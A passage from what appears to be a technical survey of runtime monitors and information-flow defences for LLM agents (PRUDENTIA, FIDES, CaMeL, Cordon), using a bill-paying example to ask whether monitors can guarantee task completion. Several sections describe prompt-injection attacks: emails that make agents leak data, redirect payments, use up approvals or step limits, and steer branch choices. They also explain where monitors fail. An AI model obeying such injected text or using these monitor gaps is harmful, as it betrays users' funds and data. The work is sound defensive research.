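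In PRUDENTIA, each tool's description includes its security policy, and the planner can see whether its conversation is still trusted, so it can predict that reading an untrusted email now will block a payment later. Before the planner reads the contents of a hidden variable, it is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next.

The agent can then either read the text and let the conversation become untrusted, which has no downside if no consequential calls remain, or ask the user to *endorse* the text, which makes it trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items, each of which needs a consequential call. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again. Otherwise, she has to approve each call separately.

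For the electricity bill, the agent would interrupt the user once whether she endorses the email or approves the payment. Endorsement is more demanding because she vouches for the whole email, including any instructions she overlooked, while approving the payment only requires her to check one payee and one amount.

PRUDENTIA leaves FIDES's label checks unchanged, so a poor plan can cost the user a completed task but can't get a forbidden call past the policy. Kolluri and colleagues prove nothing about completion. Instead, they measure how much the agent can do without help. For $n$ tasks, let $\tau_i$ be the agent's trace on task $i$, $[\![t_i]\!]$ the set of traces that complete the task, and $v(\tau_i)$ the number of calls that need the user's permission. The completion rate with at most $k$ requests per task is

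$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,i : \tau_i \in [\![t_i]\!] \,\wedge\, v(\tau_i) \le k\,\}\bigr|$$

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without asking the user. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made secure agents look worse than they are. These studies measured secure agents at TCR@0 but compared them with undefended agents that could take any number of consequential actions without asking. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask before most such actions.

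The table shows the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The basic agent asks before every consequential call, and the labelled version asks only when a call fails a policy check. The last column gives the total number of requests in completed tasks, averaged over five repetitions.

| Agent | TCR@0 | Requests to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
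| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA made about half as many requests as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks when requests were unlimited (73.2% versus 75.7%). Knowing the rules mainly reduced the agent's dependence on the user. The tests also assume that the user approves every request in a task that the agent completes. A real user may be busy or say no, and only TCR@0 does not depend on the user's answers.

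On WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks with injections, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and never had to ask the user. With GPT-4o on simulated GitLab pages, it completed 75.0% of tasks, compared with 64.6% for the basic agent, which the injections often distracted. But WASP is an easy case for this design because its only user tasks are upvoting a post and commenting on one, and the agent never needs to read untrusted text to decide how to do either.

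### If the bank rejects every payment

One way to compare the four designs is to suppose that the user has approved the payment, the bank keeps rejecting it, and the rules or the contract require a confirmed payment.

| Design | What happens | Completion claim |
|---|---|---|
| MENTOR | It blocks `done` and keeps suggesting the payment, until the call limit | `done` before the limit means that no duty is open |
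| Agent-C | The agent may stop, but the run ends with an error | A safe ending means that the trace satisfies the rules |
| Subgoal authorization (Zhu and Wang) | The top-level goal cannot close | Proved: if it closes, the goal predicate holds |
| PRUDENTIA | The label checks do not test whether the final answer is true | None; completion is measured |

The claims for MENTOR, Agent-C and subgoal authorization are all forms of partial correctness, although only Zhu and Wang state theirs as a theorem about the task's goal. MENTOR is the only one of the four that pushes the agent towards an unfulfilled duty. This helps if the bank's server is down for a minute. If the bank has closed the account, pushing the agent only uses up the remaining calls, and the user would learn sooner from Agent-C's error ending that her bill may be unpaid.

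## Whether a runtime monitor can enforce completion at all

MENTOR can push an agent towards paying an unpaid bill, but it cannot guarantee that the agent pays. What a monitor could guarantee depends on whether it can stop a run, hold calls back, or make calls itself. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory for ordinary programs before language model agents existed. That theory carries over to agents, except that many of an agent's actions cannot be undone.

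### Monitors that stop a run

Schneider studied monitors that track a program's steps and end the run when the next step would break the policy. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. The monitor cannot predict later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor must reject an unacceptable partial run even if a later step would have repaired it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

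In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid for a service, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide it, but the seller can respond by doing nothing. Telling the program about a refusal, as most agent monitors do, does not help. Schneider found that monitors that can either notify a program or stop it enforce the same policies as monitors that can only stop it. *VIGIL* (2026) describes an agent monitor that stays within this limit, with policies written as temporal safety properties.

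### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues gave the monitor more power with the *edit automaton*, which can suppress an action while the program continues as if it had happened, then carry it out later. This lets it enforce some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. The automaton withholds every action until the program writes the record, then releases them all. If the program never writes it, no action is carried out, so the rule still holds.

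The monitor thus enforces a liveness property without initiating any action. Ligatti and colleagues prove that this works only if the policy allows the empty run, in which nothing happens. The empty run satisfies "every payment is eventually confirmed" because it contains no payments, but it violates "the bill gets paid", so even an edit automaton cannot enforce the user's actual request on an agent that proposes nothing.

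An edit automaton can also insert actions, such as the missing payment, but it cannot determine whether the agent was about to pay anyway. If it pays early, it changes the order of calls in some runs that would have been compliant, which strict transparency forbids.

Withholding actions also works only if, at some point, everything withheld forms a valid run. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. It opens A, opens B, closes A, opens C, closes B, and so on. It eventually closes each file, but some file is always open, so the monitor can never release anything. An assistant that starts each new payment before confirming the last one would cause the same problem.

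Chen, Dong and colleagues built a practical version for agents in *Cordon* (2026). Cordon makes local changes on a shadow copy and holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole and either releases everything or discards it. In 45 workflows that ended in policy violations when run without protection, Cordon intercepted every violation before it took effect, while adaptations of existing defences intercepted 14. On two standard benchmarks without attacks, Chen and colleagues found no loss of task correctness beyond measurement variance.

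An outbox doesn't help when the agent needs a result from outside before it can continue. While the payment sits in the outbox, the bank cannot confirm it, so the agent cannot truthfully tell the flatmate that it went through. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for email, where a monitor cannot wait for the reply to a message before deciding whether to send it.

### Ray's theorem for irreversible calls

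Ray starts with calls that cannot be delayed. His monitor, which he calls a *gate*, has access to the calls that have already taken effect and the one the agent now proposes. It must immediately allow the proposed call, block it or substitute another. A blocked call is not added to the record of effects.

In his first theorem, Ray assumes that the gate can evaluate the policy's conditions without error and that the policy permits at least one run. A gate can then be sound and transparent for the policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise which histories are still good. To recognise them, Ray's gates use a finite set of states plus registers and counters, such as one counter for the total paid to each recipient.

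One half of the proof constructs the gate, which tracks the history and blocks exactly the calls that would make it bad. A compliant run contains no such call, so the gate does not alter it.

For the other half, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for a policy $P$ that is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run $x$ that never passes a point of no return. However far it has gone, some compliant run begins in the same way:

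$$x \notin P, \qquad \forall t\;\exists z^{(t)} \in P:\; z^{(t)}_{\le t} = x_{\le t}$$

Suppose the agent proposes the calls of $x$ one by one. At step $t$, the gate has observed nothing that distinguishes $x$ from $z^{(t)}$, so transparency requires it to allow the next call of $z^{(t)}$, which is also the next call of $x$. By induction, the gate allows all of $x$, so it is not sound.

Ray applies this to the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, where confirming is another call by the agent, such as sending the flatmate a receipt. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has three options:

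- If it blocks the payment, it spoils the compliant run in which the agent pays and then confirms.
- If it allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the run breaks the rule and the gate cannot take the money back.
- If it substitutes a call with a different effect, it alters the compliant run. A substitute with the same effect leaves the gate where it was.

Making the monitor's decisions random does not help either, because transparency would have to hold with probability one. An edit automaton could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, but it cannot do this when calls are irreversible. Designers could instead give up transparency and block all payments, which would enforce the rule but leave every bill unpaid.

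*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that a monitor limited to suppressing actions always outputs a subsequence of the actions the program proposed. Such a monitor therefore cannot add a payment the program omitted.

### What transparency saves

Transparency still gives the user something: the gate never ruins a compliant run. Compare the same agent with and without a transparent gate, under the same conditions. Whenever the agent would have completed the task without breaking the policy, the gate does not intervene, and the run goes ahead as before. Therefore

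$$\Pr[\text{completes, with gate}] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{completes and complies, without gate}]$$

If an agent without a gate completes 80 out of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 25 of those 80, it should still complete at least 55 with the gate.

The inequality does not settle the other 45 tasks. Soundness requires only that the history of effects stay good, and it does after a refusal. A gate that ends the run at the first violation is sound and transparent, and so is one that blocks the same call a thousand times. Substitution can reduce the harm of wrongly blocking a call, but Ray proves that it does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

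For some policies, no fully transparent gate exists. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that if no algorithm can always decide whether a call meets its contract, every safe gate that always reaches a decision must reject some call that meets it. Ray describes a class of rules that avoids this difficulty. It includes capping spending per recipient, requiring login before access, and banning messages after the user withdraws permission.

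### Deadlines and the final report

A deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, but enforcing it doesn't guarantee completion. Suppose the agent must confirm each payment within the next three calls that take effect. After the payment and two lookups, the gate blocks everything except the confirmation. If the agent keeps proposing lookups, the record stays at "pay, lookup, lookup" and the confirmation is never sent, even though the gate has enforced the deadline.

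Schneider also noted that a monitor can enforce a limit on waiting time measured in execution steps by halting the program before the limit, but not a limit measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program halts. If a bill is due on Friday, a monitor can record on Saturday that the agent missed the deadline, but it would be more useful to warn the user on Thursday, when she can still pay the bill herself.

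A monitor can take an action the agent missed only if the system lets the monitor take that action itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) therefore distinguishes events that an enforcer can *suppress* from those it can *cause*. For instance, an enforcer can delete personal data when the law requires it if the database provides an interface for deletion. In the electricity bill example, the system would need trusted code that pays on Thursday evening if the agent hasn't. That code would need to know the payee and the amount and have the user's approval, so it would be more like a standing order than a monitor. It could send the payment request but couldn't make the bank accept it.

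Even a monitor with such powers can reach a state where every available action breaks a rule. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) proves that enforcers that must respond at every step without delay can enforce a property only if every state they can reach has an acceptable next event. If the user hasn't approved the payment by the last possible moment, the monitor must either allow an unapproved payment or miss the deadline.

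Another way to turn the duty into a safety property is to attach it to the agent's final report:

$$\neg\mathit{done}\;\mathbf{W}\;(\mathit{paid} \wedge \mathit{told})$$

MENTOR enforces this kind of rule by blocking `done`. Soteria checks for outstanding duties at the end of a task. He et al. describe this check as part of Soteria's "liveness enforcement", but at runtime it guarantees only partial correctness.

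The check is still worth having because agents often omit required steps, which a gate that looks only for forbidden calls would miss. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) analyzed runs by GLM-5.3 on SusVibes, a benchmark that scores functionality and safety separately, and found that 56.92% of runs omitted a safety-critical action, while 30.00% contained a forbidden one.

### When the policy needs a judge

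So far we have assumed that the gate can always tell whether a call breaks the policy, which is realistic for many rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) estimates that ordinary code can enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often just by validating a call's arguments. A rule against sending personal data to strangers is harder to enforce because it requires judging what counts as personal data. A language model making that judgment will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes block a compliant call.

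Ray measures the trade-off with the curve $\mathrm{roc}(\beta)$, the lowest possible rate of false blocks when the gate misses a share $\beta$ of violations. No rule that uses the same information can do better, however many judges it combines. In one of his synthetic tests, the judge's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for compliant calls and 2.5 for violations, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The gate blocks every call that scores above a threshold.

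Suppose paying the electricity bill takes five calls, and the designer wants to limit the risk $\delta$ that any violation gets through during the run. She assumes the worst case, in which all five proposals are violations, and treats the judge's errors as independent. By Ray's formula, the gate may then miss at most

$$\beta = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/5}$$

of violations per call. The table follows from these assumptions. Its last column shows how often a fully compliant five-call run gets through without a single false block.

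| Accepted risk per run | Violations missed per call | Compliant calls blocked | Compliant runs left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.4% | 21% | 30% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 43% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 65% | 0.5% |

A designer who expects only one in five proposals to be a violation can use a less strict gate. At a risk of 5%, the gate would then block 19% of compliant calls and leave 34% of compliant runs untouched.

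Real judges can be worse than this synthetic one. Ray had 23 of them score AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, seeing only a short instruction for each. With a 10% risk target, the gate based on Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the attacker goals and blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. With a 5% target, there were too few violations to calibrate on, so all 23 gates blocked everything.

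Giving the judge better information can shift the curve. In another test, Ray gave judges pairs of identical calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97% of pairs, but a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 56%, counting ties as half.

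### Refusals that change the next proposal

These calculations treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent usually tries something else after a refusal. Ray shows with a two-step example that no data from runs without a gate can reveal how this will affect task completion.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each propose a first call that is a violation with probability 0.2, and a judge gives every call the same score. If the gate allows the first call, both agents behave identically, so their records from runs without a gate look the same. If the gate blocks it, A follows with a harmless call, while B proposes another call that is a violation with probability 0.2. A gate that must never let a violation through has to block both agents' first calls and B's second call. On average, it blocks 0.8 compliant calls per run for A and 1.6 for B.

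A gate can do better if it keeps a record of the calls it has refused. In Ray's retry model, the judge gives the first call a high score 40% of the time. A high-scoring first call is a violation with probability 0.8, and a low-scoring one with probability 0.2. After a refusal, the agent's second call always gets the same low score, but it is a violation with probability 0.6 if the refused call scored high and only 0.02 if it scored low. The gate should therefore treat a retry as risky after a high-scoring call and allow it after a low-scoring one. With a 5% limit on unsafe runs, the best gate with memory wrongly blocks 0.551 calls per run on average, compared with 1.137 for the best gate with a fixed threshold.

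Ray also ran a small agent, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on AgentDojo's four suites with and without gates, in 949 attacked runs per condition. This agent is much weaker than current frontier models. The strict gate used a judge with 3 billion parameters, while the light gate used a judge with 7 billion parameters and a higher threshold.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
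|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

In the workspace suite, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In banking, it blocked 91% of calls, but completion barely changed, from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of blocked calls therefore poorly predicts how much task completion will fall. Ray then repeated the test on the three suites where attacks had succeeded. In 34 cases an attack worked only without the strict gate, but in 5 it worked only with the gate, because a refusal had led the agent to take different steps.

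### Whether any permitted run completes the task

Even a perfect agent fails if the policy leaves no way to do the task. Access control researchers have studied this problem in business processes, where rules determine who may carry out which step. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) defines the *workflow satisfiability problem* as whether some assignment of people to steps completes every step without breaking the policy.

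Suppose a household divides each payment into three steps: enter the details, approve them, and pay. Either the assistant or the user may enter the details and pay, but only the user may approve, and she may not approve details she entered herself. Normally the assistant enters the details, the user approves them, and the assistant pays. One day the assistant can't read the bill, so the user enters the details herself. The policy permits this step, so a monitor that checks one step at a time would allow it, even though nobody can then approve the payment.

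*The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) describes how to check a partly finished workflow by treating the person who performed each completed step as the only one allowed to perform it, and then solving the satisfiability problem again. A monitor could do this before every step and refuse any step that would make completion impossible. Dos Santos and Ranise also discuss *resiliency*, meaning that the workflow can still be completed when some people are absent. The household's workflow is not resilient, because no one can approve anything while the user is away.

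For an agent, the corresponding test resembles MENTOR's standard for a safe call, with the user's goal added. The trace so far, $t$, must still have a continuation that obeys the policy and reaches the goal:

$$\exists \beta:\; t\beta \in P \cap \mathit{Goal}$$

Once a trace fails this test, no later event can make it pass, so "the task can still be completed" is a safety property, although "the task gets completed" is not. By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce the first property if it can compute the test and every change goes through it. Outside events, such as a user refusing or a bank account being closed, don't go through the gate and can still make the task impossible.

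The test can also require a lot of computation. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) notes that workflow satisfiability is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The problem can be even harder for agents. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, no algorithm can always decide whether a run can reach a given forbidden state. The same proof works if that state represents the finished task instead.

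### A theorem that would settle the dispute

Ray's theorem covers every possible stream of proposals, including that of an agent that never proposes the payment. A guarantee of completion from a monitor that only allows or denies calls must therefore assume something about the agent. It would be enough to show that

- the task is at most $n$ successful calls from completion, and no call that the gate permits sets it back;
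- at every attempt, the agent proposes a permitted call that brings the task closer with probability at least $p$, whatever it has read and however often the gate has refused it;
- such a call succeeds with probability at least $r$, whatever happened before.

Each attempt then makes progress with probability at least $pr$. The agent completes the task with probability one, after an expected number of attempts of at most

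$$\frac{n}{p\,r}$$

With $n = 5$, $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.9$, that is about 11 attempts. The gate can help with the first condition by refusing calls that lead to dead ends, and the third is a fairness assumption about the tools. The dispute is about $p$. Ray doesn't bound it, and his experiment shows that refusals change what the agent proposes next. MENTOR comes closest by influencing token probabilities, but this acts on the choice of tool and doesn't ensure the right arguments.

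A monitor could guarantee completion of every task that meets the other two conditions if someone proved a positive lower bound on $p$ for an agent that reads hostile text. But if an attacker can write an email that drives $p$ to zero, no such monitor can guarantee that the bill gets paid. Trusted code would have to make the payment itself to guarantee that.

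## What an attacker can still prevent

An attacker who can't make the assistant pay a stranger may instead try to stop it from paying the electricity company. This is called denial of service, and the property it attacks is availability. Agent designers have mostly not tried to protect availability. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that none of the defences it selected protected it, although researchers had already demonstrated attacks that trap agents in endless loops.

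CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA share a threat model. According to Kolluri and colleagues, all three systems trust the user, the planner's model and the tools' code. The attacker controls only some of the data that the tools return, but that can be enough to delay a task, get it refused, or make the agent do it wrongly without breaking a rule.

### An approval that someone else uses

PlanTERS, Dongol's framework, includes an agent that answers email for a user called Alice. In each round, the agent reads an email, receives the reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. The attacker cannot forge an approval, but in one version, Tool Approval, each approval allows one message with any content. Another version, Call Approval, allows only the exact reply that Alice approved.

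Suppose the attacker emails a request for Alice's private data, and the model follows it after Alice has approved her reply but before the plan sends that reply.

| Step | Tool Approval | Call Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Alice approves her reply | One message of any kind may go out | Only this reply may go out |
| The model tries to send the private data | The monitor allows it, which uses up the approval | The monitor denies it and keeps the approval |
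| The plan tries to send Alice's reply | The monitor denies it | The monitor allows it |

With Tool Approval, the attacker gets the data and Alice's reply never goes out. The reply would be blocked even if no data leaked, because an injected message containing only the attacker's own text would still use up the approval. If that happened in every round, the attacker would learn nothing about Alice, so there would be no leak under Dongol's definition of security, even though the agent never sent any of her replies.

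For Call Approval, Dongol proves a liveness result that holds under attack. If injections can only request messages, and the model cannot obey them forever, the agent eventually sends every reply that Alice approves and sends nothing else. An injected call that matches her reply does no harm, because it only sends the reply early.

The condition about obeying forever matters because, in the model of the agent, an injected call takes the place of the plan's next step, which has to wait. A language model that obeyed an injection at every step would delay the plan forever, even if the monitor denied every injected call. An interpreter could prevent this by running the plan's next step after, say, ten calls that aren't in the plan.

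Two other premises are part of the framework itself. Emails and approvals always arrive, and "sent" means only that the monitor allowed the call.

Limits on the number of calls have the same weakness as Tool Approval. In another of Dongol's examples, the monitor allows one message per run, and the injection triggers that message before the agent can send the planned one. He recommends making the limited calls before any untrusted content arrives. This works for an agent that sends out a calendar and then reads an email, but not for the assistant paying the electricity bill, because it has to read the email first.

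### Refusals on demand

Zhu and Wang concede that denial of service remains possible in their system, because the checker blocks the run when evidence is incomplete. They also assume a stronger attacker than CaMeL does. This attacker may control the planner's proposals, the output of other agents and the order of requests, and can therefore stop the task by having the planner propose nothing useful. Their safety theorem holds whatever the planner does, so it cannot guarantee that the planner will act.

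An attacker might need less than this to prevent completion. If an outside change alters any fact that an authorization depends on, Zhu and Wang's protocol suspends the run until the agent obtains a new authorization. An attacker who could cause such a change before every action could keep the agent asking for authorization indefinitely. Zhu and Wang report no such attack, but their rules allow it.

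Labels can also let outsiders cause refusals. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that lists everyone who may have written a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the new label lists the writers of both. Suppose a household keeps its bills in a shared document, and the policy permits payments based only on text by the user and her flatmate. If a stranger adds a comment to the document, even one that contains no instructions, the stranger becomes a possible writer of everything the agent derives from the whole document, and the policy blocks the payment. Labelling each comment separately would prevent this, as long as the agent never has to read the comments and the bills together.

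Attackers can also waste resources. Costa and colleagues mention attacks that make an agent take more turns or use expensive tools, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list resource exhaustion among attackers' aims. A step limit limits the waste, but an attacker can still prevent completion by keeping the agent busy until it reaches the limit. Monitors that use a language model as a judge are more exposed than those that apply fixed rules. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports attacks that increased delays by a factor of up to 148.

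### Wrong answers from the quarantined model

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can make the quarantined model return a wrong result. In their example, the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack, but one email contains an instruction to write an empty summary. The agent follows its plan and sends the empty summary. They suggest also requiring trusted arguments, but that would block correct summaries too, just as it blocks the genuine electricity bill.

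Dongol finds the same problem in an agent with CaMeL-style tags. The agent has the quarantined model write a reply using Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, and the monitor blocks anything derived from private data. Dongol proves that this agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but only because the monitor also blocks the reply an honest model would write.

A wrong answer is more expensive when the agent is making a payment. *IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that fixes all consequential calls in advance. In its example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill of 98.70 stored in a file, and an attacker has inserted an instruction into the file to send 1,000 dollars to another account. The plan already contains a payment with blanks for the amount and the recipient, so the attacker only needs the agent to fill them in wrongly.

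As a countermeasure, An and colleagues let the model first respond to the injected instruction with a fake payment, which the system never carries out, and then fill in the real one. This works only if the model can tell the instruction apart from the bill. If the attacker had written the bill itself, with the wrong account number in the usual place, the model would have no separate instruction to find.

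### Steering a permitted branch

An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan may still influence which branch the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and adapts CaMeL's separation of planning and reading to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes branches in advance for the situations it expects, such as a cookie banner or a login page. During the run, quarantined models describe the screen and answer yes-or-no questions about it. A misleading advertisement can produce a false answer and send the agent down a branch meant for another situation.

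These plans average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in the plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps in the larger plans are fallbacks that a given run never uses. The planner needs the branches because it can't revise the plan after seeing the screen. But an attacker may be able to influence which path the agent takes at any branch that depends on what the screen shows.

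The plan for the electricity bill needs only one such branch:

```python
if ask_quarantined("Is there an unpaid bill in [inbox]?", output=bool):
    pay_bill()
else:
    send_message(user, "There is no bill to pay.")
```

A FIDES policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model because the answer carries only one bit. But if that bit decides whether the agent pays a bill, a stranger's email can stop the payment by making the model answer "no", even though the policy permits every call the agent makes.

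Foerster and colleagues examined two ways to catch false readings: comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and asking a second model. They designed an attack to test the limits of each. They conclude that any defence against false readings in these agents will be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by checking the web requests and tool calls that the agent sends out. In its system, COBRA, a trusted model lists the sites, tools and values each branch may use before the agent sees the screen. A fake cookie banner then can't take the agent to a site outside that list. But an attacker can still select any branch that meets the constraints, and a branch that tells the user there is no bill would probably meet them. COBRA also merges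 five plans into one to cover more situations, which should help the agent finish its tasks but may also give an attacker more branches to choose from.

The map-reduce pattern works better for the inbox. A separate quarantined model reads each email, and ordinary code answers "yes" if any model reports a bill. A stranger's email then can't affect how another model reads the genuine one, but it can still produce a false "yes", which leaves the agent with two bills and no way to know which is real.

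### Two inboxes that look the same

None of these papers makes the argument that follows, but it shows why no architecture can solve that last problem without better information. Suppose the company's account number appears only in one email, and the attacker can alter that email. Compare two cases:

- The company's account is $a$, and the email says $a$.
- The company's account is $b$, but the attacker has changed the email to say $a$.

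The user's request and every tool result the agent can obtain before paying are the same in both cases, so the agent behaves the same way in both. If it pays $a$, it pays the bill in one case and the attacker in the other. If it refuses, it loses no money but leaves the bill unpaid in both cases.

Making the agent's choice random doesn't help. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the agent makes a single payment, to $a$, after reading this email, and let $p_b$ be the same for $b$. It can't do both, so

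$$p_a + p_b \le 1$$

In at least one of the two cases, then, the agent pays the company with probability at most one half. With $m$ possible accounts instead of two, the worst-case probability is at most $1/m$. If the user requires that the agent never pay the wrong account, then $p_a = 0$, so the agent won't pay even when the email is genuine.

Costa and colleagues' definition of realizing a task leads to the same conclusion. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the states of the data in the two cases. The agent makes the same payment in both, but no sequence of actions solves both:

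$$[\![t]\!]\,d_1 \cap [\![t]\!]\,d_2 = \varnothing$$

A planner therefore cannot realize the task if both states are possible, even with a perfect model.

The argument fails if the agent can consult something that differs between the two cases, such as a payee saved last year or a bank that checks the name on the account before it sends the money. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. That would distinguish the company's email from a stranger's, but not from one sent by someone who has broken into the company's mail system. Asking the user helps if she knows the account number from another source; otherwise she is relying on the same email as the agent.

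An agent needs fewer sources for security than for guaranteed task completion. Suppose the agent can ask several sources for an account number, and the attacker controls at most $f$ of them. With $f+1$ sources, at least one is honest, so the agent can avoid paying the wrong account by paying only when they all agree. To pay the right account every time, it needs $2f+1$ sources, so that the honest ones form a majority. If there are only two sources and the attacker controls one, the agent can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is right.

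### The form of a valid theorem

A theorem about completion therefore has to state what the attacker does not control. Its general form is

$$A_{\mathit{sources}} \wedge A_{\mathit{models}} \wedge A_{\mathit{tools}} \wedge A_{\mathit{user}} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{Goal}$$

and it must hold for everything an attacker can do without making the left side false. Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee specification. For the electricity bill, the assumptions might be:

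| Assumption about | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The bill arrives, and most sources of the account number are honest | Missing and forged bills |
| Models | The planner writes a correct plan, and the quarantined model reads the bill correctly whatever the other emails contain | Wrong answers and steered branches |
| Tools | The bank eventually accepts a valid payment | Permanent outages and rejections |
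| User | She answers the request for approval and approves the correct payment | Unanswered requests and mistaken refusals |

The architecture must provide the rest, for instance by ensuring that only the approved payment can use up the approval and that other people's text can't use up the step limit.

Yu and Gligor addressed a similar problem in ordinary computer systems in *A Specification and Verification Method for Preventing Denial of Service* (1990). They argued that fair access to a shared service is not enough to prevent denial of service. Users must also keep to "user agreements", which constrain how they use the service, and nobody can prove that everyone gets served unless the specification includes these agreements. An agent's approvals and step limit resemble shared services because both the plan and the injected text draw on them. The attacker won't keep to any agreement, so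 the monitor has to enforce one, as Call Approval does.

Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from temporal formulas, also uses specifications of the form "if the assumption holds, the goal is reached." Researchers in that field know that a program can satisfy such a specification by making the assumption false. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the agent pays the bill if the user answers every request for approval. An agent would satisfy this theorem without paying the bill if it sent the user 200 requests and she stopped answering. The theorem should therefore also limit how many requests the agent may send.

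Dongol's result for Call Approval already has the right form because it states its assumptions and concludes that something eventually happens. Zhu and Wang also state their assumptions but prove only partial correctness. A useful next step would be to extend Dongol's proof to an agent whose payments can fail and whose account numbers come from a quarantined model. A successful proof would show which assumptions about the bank and the model such an agent needs.

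The theorem could cover more tasks the more often its assumptions hold, and researchers could measure how often they do. For each payment made by a real assistant, they could check whether the account number comes from a source that outsiders can't change. If nine in ten payments went to saved payees, the assumption about sources would be realistic for most payments. Costa and colleagues' labels for AgentDojo don't measure this, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks targets it.

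Researchers would also need tests in which the attacker's only aim is to make the task fail. Costa and colleagues used an attack designed to make the agent carry out an extra task, but someone who only wanted the bill to go unpaid would write a different email. The attacker in these tests should also be able to predict the plan approximately, as Foerster and colleagues assume. If the attack stopped a task that the theorem covers, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have been false in that run, and the log could help researchers find out which.

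## Whether the proved goal is the user's goal

A completion theorem applies to a goal written as a formula, but users state their goals in ordinary language. A request such as "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox and tell my flatmate it's paid" fits several formulas.

| Words | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the electricity bill" | The newest bill | Every unpaid bill from the company |
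| "pay" | Make a payment now | Make sure the company has been paid |
| "tell" | Send a message | Make sure the flatmate reads it |
| "it's paid" | The bank has accepted the transfer | The money has reached the company |

Suppose a direct debit settled the bill yesterday. The goal predicate for the bill includes the condition "one payment". If that means one payment during this run, the agent has to pay the bill again. If it means one payment in total, the agent only has to message the flatmate.

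Lahiri (2024) points out in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* that a computer can check a program against a specification, but no algorithm can ensure that the specification matches what the user meant. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can judge whether it does.

### Goals that are too weak or too strong

Let $U$ be the set of runs the user would accept, and $\Phi$ the set of runs that satisfy the formula. The formula can be wrong in two ways:

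$$\Phi \setminus U \neq \varnothing \;\;\text{(too weak)} \qquad\qquad U \setminus \Phi \neq \varnothing \;\;\text{(too strong)}$$

A goal that is too weak accepts runs the user would reject. One example is the goal that a model extracted for CaMeLoT from the request to change the password if recent transactions look suspicious:

$$\mathbf{AG}(\mathit{call\_get\_transactions} \rightarrow \mathbf{EF}(\mathit{call\_update\_password}))$$

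An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so any plan that never fetches the transactions satisfies the formula, including one with no steps. Adding $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_get\_transactions})$ would rule these plans out.

Experts make the same mistake. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that returns the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

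A goal that is too strong rejects good plans. Suppose the goal for the bill is $\mathbf{AF}(\mathit{call\_pay})$ and a careful planner writes:

```python
if not already_paid(bill):
    pay(payee, amount)
send_message(flatmate, "The electricity bill is paid.")
```

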